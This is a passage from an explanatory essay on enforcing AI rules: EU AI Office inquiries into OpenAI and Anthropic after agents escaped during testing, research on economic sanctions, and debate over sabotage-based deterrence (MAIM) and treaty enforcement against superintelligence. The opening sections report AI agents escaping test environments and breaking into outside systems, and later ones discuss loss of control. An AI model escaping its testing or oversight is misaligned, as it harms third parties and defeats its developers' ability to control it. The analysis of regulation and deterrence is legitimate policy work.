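On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A larger fine wouldn't help much with that, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, though it might persuade the company to watch its agents more closely.

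The answers to the Commission's requests for information arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it had not formally accused either company of anything when the press reported an EU investigation.

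A formal case would have to overcome the AI Act's exemption for pre-market research and testing. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the escapes because the agents were being tested when they got out. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources described another route, treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling them.

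The choice between these arguments would affect which developers could be penalized. Suppose two developers run equally careless tests, and one developer's agent breaks into a hospital in Lyon while the other's breaks into a hospital in Chicago. If the law applies only when an escaped model affects Europe, the Commission can punish the first developer but not the second. If the Commission can punish poor risk assessment, both are liable, and in principle so is a third developer whose careless test did no damage. A smaller penalty for the careless act can then replace an enormous one for the disaster, as with the chemical tank in the economists' example.

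If the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, the Commission can't punish anyone until a model is on sale. Developers would then have a reason to use their most capable models internally for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic could also point out that the July attacks took place before the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August, although their duties under the Act had applied for a year. A court may have to settle both points. Until then, neither company can be sure what the Commission can demand, which weakens both the threat and the assurance.

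### Too few inspectors and postponed duties

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Two contested cases against companies with large legal departments could occupy much of the safety unit. Virkkunen has also said evaluating the newest models takes time and is getting harder.

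Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November, campaign groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers published an open letter asking EU leaders to back every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also wanted officials to check developers' claims about their models, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

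Meanwhile, an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, until 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys will start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the law cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Enforcement depends on many authorities, so the threat weakened when some of them weren't ready, even though none voted against it. The new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another delay, but they have now seen the EU postpone these duties once.

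The postponement didn't cover the most advanced models, and the same law banned offering or using AI systems in the EU that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times reports that national authorities and the AI Office will both enforce it, that individuals can go to court themselves, and that fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. A company that makes such an app therefore can't escape enforcement by winning over a single regulator, though it may if nobody can find its owner.

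### Pressure from the United States

Most leading AI developers are American, so punishing them could start a quarrel between governments. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules discriminated against American companies. That September, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, reportedly after postponing the announcement by several days because its trade commissioner objected. Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day the fine was announced.

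In December 2025, the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US government later barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. A fine on an AI company could have similar consequences, and if the US responded with tariffs, they would hurt exporters who had no part in the case.

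The pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. But the pressure may have made penalties smaller. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million under a digital competition law. The fine was less than 0.2% of Apple's turnover, while the law allows up to 10%. However, first fines under a new law are often modest, and nobody outside the Commission can say how large this one would have been without Trump's threats.

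Pressure could also influence cases that never become public. Uuk cites a New York Times report that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November will do little to protect the Commission from retaliation, because the US president can impose many tariffs without Congress.

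### How long to wait for a first fine

As of early December 2026, the Commission was not known to have found any developer in breach of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, or to have fined one under them. After four months, this is weak evidence that it is unwilling to punish developers. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its case against X almost four months later and fined the company two years after that. Its case about fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms began in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic around the new year and moves as fast as it did against X, the first fine will come around the end of 2028.

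Other signs would appear sooner. If the Commission closed its inquiries without publishing a reason, or was still exchanging questions with the two companies at the end of 2027, developers could reasonably conclude that it was reluctant to act. If it used its access to a model's code and weights to carry out a formal evaluation, that would suggest the opposite, even without a fine. So would binding commitments with dates and tests that outsiders could check. Developers may decide what to do before any of these signs appear, since several generations of models could come out before the end of 2028.

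## Whether threatened economic sanctions change states' behaviour

A state can't fine another state as the European Commission fines a company, so it usually threatens economic sanctions instead. It cuts off trade, aid or loans, or threatens to, until the target changes a policy. States have done this often enough for researchers to count the results.

For decades, economic sanctions appeared to have a poor record. The best-known catalogue, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, rated 34% of sanctions between 1900 and 1990 as successful, and only 24% of those imposed after 1973. Robert Pape reassessed the same cases and judged about 5% successful. But Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, pointed out that only five of the catalogue's 116 cases had ended at the threat stage, and that nearly all the rest were imposed sanctions.

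### The successes that go missing

As with fines, sanctions are not imposed when the threat of them works, so a study of imposed sanctions covers mostly states that ignored the threat. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the cases they can easily find are not typical of all cases.

Suppose enforcers make 100 threats and 40 targets give in at once. The enforcers quietly drop 20 of the other threats and impose sanctions in the remaining 40 cases, after which 10 more targets give in.

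| What a researcher counts | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed sanctions only | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| All threats, with any imposed sanction counted as a failure | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| All threats, whenever the target gave in | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Threats that ended without sanctions | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| All threats, plus 50 states that behaved because they expected one | 100 | 150 | 67% |

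The 50% figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to make a threat, and the 25% figure to one deciding whether to carry it out. A legislature considering a standing law against some kind of behaviour would need the last row, which is the hardest to fill in because it requires working out which states would otherwise have misbehaved.

Governments also hide their threats. Drezner notes that a target doesn't want to be seen giving in, and that an enforcer may want to spare an ally embarrassment or conceal that it backed down. The 50% would rise to 56% if researchers missed half of the 20 dropped threats, and fall to 38% if they missed half of the early concessions.

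### Counting threats as well as sanctions

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) tried to fill the gap with the TIES dataset, which they describe in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*. The dataset has 1,412 cases, taken mostly from news archives. The enforcer only threatened sanctions in 567 cases and imposed them in 845.

The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Targets partly or fully gave in to the demand in 384 cases, or 27%. Including negotiated settlements raises this to 576 cases, or 41%. For a third measure, the people coding the cases judged how far each side got what it wanted, and the enforcer did better than the target in 454 cases, or 32%. In all three rates, 388 cases with an ongoing or unknown outcome are counted as failures. Without those cases, the rates are 37.5%, 56% and 44%.

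Of the 576 successes on the broader definition, 262 came before any sanctions were imposed and 314 came afterwards. The success rate was 46% for cases that stopped at a threat and 37% for cases that went on to sanctions, again counting unknown outcomes as failures. The selection argument implies a gap in this direction, but the gap is not large.

Drezner's argument comes from bargaining theory. Imposed sanctions hurt both sides, so both would do better to reach the same settlement without them. Suppose the target would lose 3 by giving in and 5 under sanctions. If it believes the threat, it should give in immediately, since waiting for the sanctions only adds to its losses. If it would lose 10 by giving in, it should hold out, and an enforcer that knew this wouldn't threaten it. With perfect information, every threat would succeed and no state would impose sanctions. In practice states do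 impose them, because each side misjudges how determined the other is, because the target fears that one concession will invite further demands, or because what they are disputing can't be divided.

Drezner gathered 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, workers' rights or the environment. American law requires officials to announce such threats formally, so fewer go unrecorded. He counted a case as a success only if the target changed its conduct rather than just promising to.

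| Dispute | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 56% of 71 | 33% of 15 |
| Workers' rights | 58% of 26 | 0% of 7 |
| Environment | 92% of 38 | 53% of 38 |
| All | 67% of 135 | 42% of 60 |

The difference for trade barriers just misses statistical significance, and there are only seven labour cases. Even so, the United States got what it wanted in 59% of all the cases, while counting only imposed sanctions would have put the success rate at 42%.

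### Objections to the counts

TIES counts a case once an official has done little more than mention sanctions as a possibility and name the offending behaviour. Almost half of the cases concern only trade, where demands are often modest. A single campaign can also produce dozens of cases, because each target counts separately. US threats to get Americans exempted from the International Criminal Court account for 71 of the 186 non-trade cases between 2000 and 2005, so a success rate based on such cases partly measures how that one policy fared.

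The TIES dataset also leaves out most cases in which a threat deters a state from acting in the first place. Standing US laws threaten sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear weapon, and Morgan and colleagues include a state only once it breaks such a law. This is sensible, since it would be absurd to count every country that complies as a success, but it means that TIES mostly measures whether threats can change something a target is already doing.

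A higher success rate for threats doesn't prove that the threats caused the concessions. If 15 of the 40 targets that gave in early in the invented example had been about to change their policy anyway, the threats would have succeeded at most 35% of the time, not 50%. As Drezner acknowledges, enforcers may also avoid threatening the most stubborn targets, which would make threats look more effective than they are. The lower success rate for imposed sanctions doesn't mean that imposing them was a mistake, because the easy targets had already given in, some of them only because the enforcer had punished others before. Tests on TIES have also given little support to Morgan and Anne Miers's bargaining model, one of those behind Drezner's argument, particularly for what happens after sanctions begin.

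### The nuclear programmes that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for cases where the threat of sanctions had deterred states from seeking nuclear weapons before any sanctions were imposed. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries pursuing nuclear weapons, and the government began to use these laws regularly. Miller found that sanctions since then have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but have failed to stop programmes already under way.

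Both results follow from how much states depended on the United States. A state that relied on American aid, trade or protection would avoid starting a programme, so the states that went ahead and were punished were mostly those that didn't need the United States. Miller found this pattern in statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and in the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple afterwards.

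States that depended on the United States sometimes started nuclear weapons programmes anyway because they underestimated the risk of sanctions. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller argues that a credible threat can still stop a programme in progress, as it did in Taiwan. But enforcement can give way to other priorities. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979. It resumed aid on a much larger scale after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help, and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons.

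American military protection may have given states close to the United States less need for nuclear weapons, but that can't be the whole explanation for their restraint, since South Korea and Taiwan had this protection when they started their programmes. Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) found the case for sanctions convincing, but two questioned how much credit sanctions deserve. Julia Macdonald noted that the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict sales in the same years, so would-be nuclear states faced a shortage of equipment as well as the threat of sanctions. Andrew Coe argued that the Soviet Union was restraining its own allies as part of a tacit bargain with Washington. Both changes would also have reduced the number of new programmes, and their effects are hard to separate statistically from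 those of the new laws.

### Keeping a coalition together

A country that buys 40% of a target's exports can cut off at most 40% of them. If other countries buy half of what it turns away, the target loses only 20% of its exports. A serious threat of sanctions therefore usually requires partners, and each partner has to believe that the others won't keep trading with the target.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin studied 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that other states were more willing to join when the leading enforcer accepted substantial costs itself and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. A leader that gives up valuable trade is unlikely to be bluffing, so its partners have less reason to fear that it will quit and leave them to bear the costs. Institutions help because a government that abandons the sanctions may lose other things it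 wants from fellow members. Martin's examples include the European Community's ban on Argentine imports during the Falklands War in 1982. Most members kept the ban at Britain's request, although Italy and Ireland withdrew after a month.

Studies disagree about whether coalitions succeed more often than single states. Several older studies found, to general surprise, that sanctions by a single state did better. Bapat and Morgan found the opposite in 2009 using the first version of the TIES dataset, and results from the larger version support their finding. Under the strict definition, and excluding unknown outcomes, 51% of sanctions with several enforcers succeeded, compared with 31% of those with one.

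But the number of enforcers may matter less than how they are organised. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 factors that other researchers had linked to success, running a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. Only two factors reliably predicted success both for threats and for imposed sanctions: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. Having several enforcers made no consistent difference once the other factors were included, and nor did the cost to the enforcer. Martin's costly leadership may therefore help to assemble a coalition without making the target more likely to give in.

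These are still correlations. Governments may take a dispute to an institution only when they already agree about it, so that agreement might explain the success, rather than the institution.

Partners can also weaken a threat before anyone carries it out, as Scott Wolford has modelled for military coalitions. A coalition leader that is ready to fight wants to show it, for example by moving troops or issuing an ultimatum, but a nervous partner may leave if the crisis escalates. The leader then softens its threat to keep the partner. A hesitant leader would have made the same mild threat, so the target can't tell whether the leader is ready to fight, and may refuse to give in to one that is.

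### The League of Nations and Italy's oil

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Within days, the League of Nations found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about 50 member states agreed to impose sanctions. From 18 November they stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned exports to Italy of certain materials, including rubber, tin and aluminium, although Italy produced plenty of aluminium itself. The ban did not cover oil, coal or steel.

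Oil mattered most, because Italy had almost none and its army depended on trucks and aircraft. The League left it out of its sanctions at first, partly because the United States, which was not a member, could have replaced the lost supplies. The American government asked its companies to limit sales to Italy but had no power to make them, and the sales grew. In December, when League members were due to discuss an oil ban, Mussolini let it be known that he would treat one as an act of war.

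Britain and France were also reluctant to lose Italy as a possible ally against Germany. Their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini a large part of Ethiopia. Newspapers published the plan that December, and Hoare had to resign, but the discussion of oil had already been postponed. This is close to the situation Wolford describes, because Britain could not threaten more than France would support, and Mussolini could see that neither wanted a confrontation.

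In February 1936, the League's experts estimated that an oil ban would take about three and a half months to work if every member joined and the United States limited its sales to their normal level. If the ban had started in November with the other sanctions, Italy would have run short in early March, two months before its troops took the Ethiopian capital. A ban that began in March would have come too late. Members never agreed on an oil ban, and they lifted the other sanctions in July.

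Italy conceded nothing, although the sanctions reduced its exports and drained its gold reserves. Mussolini could expect them to end once he had won. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini said in 1938 that an oil ban would have forced him to withdraw within a week. The remark is weak evidence that a ban would have worked, because the experts' estimate makes a week implausible and Mussolini may have enjoyed exaggerating how narrowly he had won.

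The League had done better with threats against small countries. Yugoslavia pulled its troops out of Albania in 1921, and Greece withdrew from Bulgaria in 1925, both before the League imposed any sanctions. These are two of the five threat-only cases in the Hufbauer catalogue. The great powers agreed with one another both times, and neither target could have threatened them with war in return. The failure over Italy is much better known, partly because the League did impose those sanctions.

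### Whaling and the Pelly Amendment

The United States has threatened sanctions over whales and other wildlife for half a century but has hardly ever imposed them. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, if American officials certify that a country's citizens are undermining a conservation agreement, the president may ban imports of fish from that country but doesn't have to. Later versions of the law extended this power to other products.

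Several early threats worked without a ban. After the United States certified Japan and the Soviet Union in 1974 for exceeding whaling quotas, both agreed to respect them. Chile, Peru and South Korea, certified in 1978 for whaling outside the international system, all joined the International Whaling Commission. Norway, certified in 1986, announced it would suspend commercial whaling after the following season. In each case, whaling was a small industry, and a ban would have endangered a more valuable trade in other seafood.

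Japan had more at stake in American waters than in whaling, because its fishing boats caught far more there than its whalers did. A second law, passed in 1979, automatically cut a certified country's fishing quota there by at least half. In 1984, Japan promised to end commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the United States agreed not to certify it. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the government had to certify Japan, but in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government could make the deal.

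Japan technically kept its promise but then began killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. The United States certified Japan in 1988 and withdrew its fishing rights. By then the threat had little force, because Japan's quota was already disappearing as the United States reserved the fish for its own fleet.

Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The United States certified it again, but President Bill Clinton decided against banning Norwegian fish imports, and Norway has continued whaling. A trade panel had recently found that a similar American ban on Mexican tuna broke international trade rules, which made a ban on Norwegian fish harder to defend. The United States has since certified Iceland several times, also without imposing a ban.

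The United States imposed the only known import ban under the law in 1994, against Taiwan, over its trade in tiger parts and rhinoceros horn. The ban covered wildlife products such as reptile-leather shoes and coral jewellery, a tiny part of Taiwan's exports. Taiwan tightened its laws and enforcement, and the United States lifted the ban after less than a year. A small penalty was enough, perhaps because Taiwan gained little from the trade and cared a great deal about its relations with Washington.

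The Pelly cases fit the reputation models fairly well. The threat worked for years while nobody had tested it, and it lost much of its force against whaling after states found that they could resume hunting with few consequences. But the early concessions were also easier to make, because public opinion in many countries had turned against whaling and some whale populations had fallen so far that hunting them was barely profitable. A government that joined the whaling commission in 1979 could still object to its later decisions, so the United States often won concessions that the target could reverse.

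### Sanctions over an AI agreement

If states agreed to limit advanced AI and one broke the agreement, the others' leverage would depend on what it still needed from them. A state that imports its best chips, or the machines for making them, would be in a position like Taiwan's when it relied on American support. Once it could produce them itself, its position would be more like Japan's after Japan had lost access to American fish. Export controls reduce this leverage, because enforcers can't threaten to withhold chips they already refuse to sell.

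Miller's results suggest threatening sanctions before a state begins a forbidden project, when it would lose little by abandoning the plan. Once the project is under way, the state has spent money, hired people and perhaps told its public that the project is vital. The threat also has to end when the state complies. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the think tank CNAS, Miller argues that the United States has undermined its own threats by punishing states that had complied. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. Iran was keeping to its 2015 nuclear agreement when the United States withdrew and restored sanctions in 2018. These cases could make a state doubt that dismantling an AI project would protect it from punishment.

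An institution with a set procedure for sanctions might help a coalition to form, but the procedure for nuclear violations is slow. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, which each member state must then implement. Iran's secret nuclear facilities came to light in 2002, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. (The 2015 agreement with Iran added a faster way to restore sanctions, known as snapback.) Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, including the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers.

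Speed is the biggest difference from the historical cases. Italy needed seven months to win its war in Ethiopia, and a nuclear programme usually takes years, but a developer may train a powerful model in a few months. Suppose a state can train a prohibited model in six months and values it at 100. Detecting the violation and agreeing on sanctions takes four months, after which the sanctions cost the state 10 a month. It has lost only 20 when the model is finished. If it expects the coalition to lift the sanctions a year after the violation began, it expects to lose 80 in total and still gains from the violation. It would be deterred if it expected them to continue until two years after the violation began, at a cost of 200, but by then the model would already exist and the enforcers' own exporters would be demanding an end to their losses. In the TIES dataset, about half of all sanctions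 cases were over within a year.

States may also have more to gain from advanced AI than from winning a dispute over whales or tariffs. Some people expect the first state with AI that matches the best humans at everything to gain a permanent military advantage over other states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning a race to build such AI would bring complete domination. But a few years of lost trade would hardly deter a government that believed it would, and that government might hope to use its advantage to get the sanctions lifted.

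Economic size matters because a large target can hurt the states that punish it. Greece could not do that in 1925, while Italy could at least threaten a naval war. A coalition that cut off trade with China or the United States would damage its members' economies within weeks, giving many of them strong reasons to leave. Size doesn't protect a state from every threat. The United States is the most frequent target in TIES, with 103 cases, but a threat to tax a few of its exports is very different from one meant to stop a project its government considers essential to national security.

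The enforcers could instead threaten the developers. A company that needs foreign chips, customers or investors may have more to lose than its government, and a ban on one company costs the enforcers less than a ban on trade with a whole country. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, treat this as a choice between pressuring firms directly and pressuring their government, which can also influence domestic firms that foreigners can't reach. For AI, direct threats would work best against a developer that sells abroad and hopes to continue, but would do little against a state laboratory that already has its chips and has nothing to sell.

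## Threats between rival states over advanced AI

Sanctions may work too slowly against a state that can train a powerful model in a few months. A rival that feared the result could try to disable the project instead, and the prospect of sabotage might deter the state from starting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

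Each great power, above all the United States and China, would be both enforcer and target. They would deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals have reason to fear such a project because a state that controlled a superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame their nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of one might destroy everybody. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

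The threatened response starts with spying and covert sabotage. It can escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect stability because large AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect, so a government that understands this has little reason to start a project that its rivals will wreck. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, let rivals inspect them and agree not to fortify them. They expect the standoff to last only until states have negotiated something better.

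The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear state deters an attack by promising to retaliate. MAIM threatens sabotage before the rival finishes developing its AI. This threat is more credible than a fine in one respect, because sabotage might still prevent the harm, while a fine can't undo a violation. Even an enforcer that cares only about the present case therefore has a reason to carry out the threat.

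### When a threat of sabotage would work

MAIM deters only if the target believes that the enforcer would rather act than do nothing, and would itself rather stop than carry on. The enforcer acts if

w × s × H > C + r × R

H is the harm it fears, w is the chance that the project causes this harm if nobody interferes, and s is the share of the risk that sabotage would remove. C is the cost of the operation, r is the chance of retaliation and R is the damage that retaliation would do.

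Suppose H is 1,000 and w is 20%, so the expected harm is 200. Covert sabotage that halved the risk would prevent 100 of that harm. If the operation costs 10 and carries a 30% chance of retaliation that does 200 in damage, the enforcer's expected loss is 70, so it acts. Bombing the data centre might remove 80% of the risk, preventing an expected harm of 160. But if it also cost 10 and carried a 60% chance of retaliation that did 500 in damage, the expected loss would be 310 and the enforcer would hold back.

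The target stops if

a × L > (1 − a) × G

Here a is the chance that a rival attacks and ends the project, G is what the target would gain by finishing it, and L is what the target would lose in an attack besides G. Suppose G is 100. If an attack would waste only the 20 that the target has yet to spend, the target continues unless a is above 83%. If an attack would also destroy other things, bringing L to 400, the target stops once a is above 20%.

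An enforcer therefore has trouble meeting both conditions at once. It can more easily justify covert sabotage, but that does the target little harm. A heavier attack frightens the target more but invites heavier retaliation. The numbers are invented, and real governments would have to guess at w and H.

### Limits that rivals can't see clearly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, agrees that states will act if a rival tries to build it. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that states could define the limit or tell when a rival had crossed it. If AI systems did 50% of a company's research this year, 70% next year and 90% the year after, a rival state that had tolerated 70% couldn't easily explain why 75% justified an attack. The final stage might also go so fast that nobody outside would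 recognise it in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AI systems doing research without people is a usable limit, and that such a fleet would take months or years to produce superintelligence by most projections. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is poor if applied too closely, because an attack that blacked out a country would be over any plausible limit, whereas a company that gradually automates its research may not know when it has crossed one.

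Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a clear limit would be hard to monitor. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials partly because the Chinese company had needed much less hardware than its American rivals. Arnold adds that research is spread across many laboratories and that spying to check on a project looks much like an attempt to steal it.

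Suppose one large project in 20 is a bid for superintelligence, and an intelligence agency raises the alarm over 80% of those bids and 10% of harmless projects. Only about 30% of its alarms would be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects. A rival that had respected the limit would still face a 10% risk of attack, so it would have less assurance that compliance would keep it safe. A government that waited for better evidence would make fewer mistakes but might act too late. Arnold fears that each side would expect the other to strike early and so try to strike first.

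Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. They are partly right, since governments that had never heard of MAIM could misread each other in the same way. But leaders might also turn to sabotage sooner if it were a normal response under their own doctrine.

MIRI also points out that a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but needs them to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. However, states would then forgo some AI that might have been harmless.

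### Whether the enforcer would dare

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of the features that make deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim knows who fired, and enough of its own missiles survive to destroy the attacker. None of this clearly holds for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this comparison judges a plan for prevention by the standards of retaliation. A state that expects anonymous sabotage may still decide that a project isn't worth starting. However, anonymity can also weaken the threat, because a government that blames a failed training run on faulty equipment misses the warning, and one that suspects sabotage may not know whose demands to meet.

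Retaliation is a more serious difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In the example of covert sabotage, even a 5% chance of a war as bad as being dominated would add 50 to the expected loss from acting, raising it from 70 to 120, which is more than the 100 that sabotage was worth.

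The enforcer also has to believe that the danger is real. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, because China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal an American model and might keep its nuclear forces safe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Nobody has observed such a recursion, so neither side can prove its case. Deterrence therefore depends on which side governments believe.

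Most people now regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks as part of their ordinary work.

History suggests that states hesitate to attack a rival's weapons program. In the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. It sounded out the Soviet Union in 1963 and got no encouragement. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, even though China couldn't have struck the American mainland at the time. China tested its first bomb a month later. But some American officials expected a small Chinese arsenal to change little, and they might have decided differently about a weapon that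 threatened to make their own arsenal useless.

Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate as China or the United States could. Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme, while Syria did not rebuild its reactor.

There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence. Perhaps no government thinks a rival is close enough to building it, or perhaps any sabotage has stayed secret. Deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is probably not the reason, since the leading developers have openly continued to pursue more capable systems.

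### Whether the target would stop

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one made before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. MIRI admits that the sample is small. Players in a war game also don't risk the destruction of real cities.

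Iskander Rehman and his co-authors at the research organisation RAND raise a related objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja. A state would lose about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, since it loses its programme either way. L is then close to zero, and the state may as well continue and risk sabotage. An enforcer could raise L by making threats unconnected with AI, but MIRI considers that much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

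Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it fortified its data centres and refused inspections, its rivals would learn what it intended. Both effects are plausible, but slowing a rival and learning its intentions achieves less than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they don't expect a state to persist in practice against such a response, but this stronger claim depends on the doubtful values of a and L.

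### Cooperation, racing or deterrence

Fear of losing can make the gain from continuing much larger. Suppose that, compared with a tie, winning the race is worth 100 more and losing it is 300 worse. A state gains 100 by continuing if it is sure its rival will stop, but 400 if it expects that stopping would let its rival win. If the chance of a successful attack is 30%, L has to exceed 233 to deter the state in the first case and 933 in the second. Proof that the rival has stopped can therefore strengthen deterrence as much as quadrupling L.

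This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. Hendrycks and Khoja also want cooperation, but they doubt that wary governments would accept inspections or a halt without some means of detecting and stopping cheats. In their view, mutual vulnerability gives states the reason to negotiate.

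Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could instead protect its AI projects, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation against saboteurs. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits. It would keep an American victory possible, which would give China more to fear.

### The enforcement ladder in a proposed treaty

Several MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). States would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed. Runs above 10²² would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A numerical limit is much easier to apply than a phrase such as "destabilising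 project". Members could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, which would give them some assurance and something to lose.

Under the draft, enforcement begins with diplomacy. A state that suspects a violation asks for an explanation, which the accused state must give within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions. At the extreme, it can recommend "protective actions", which may include pre-emptive action to stop a project. The draft bases these on the right to self-defence.

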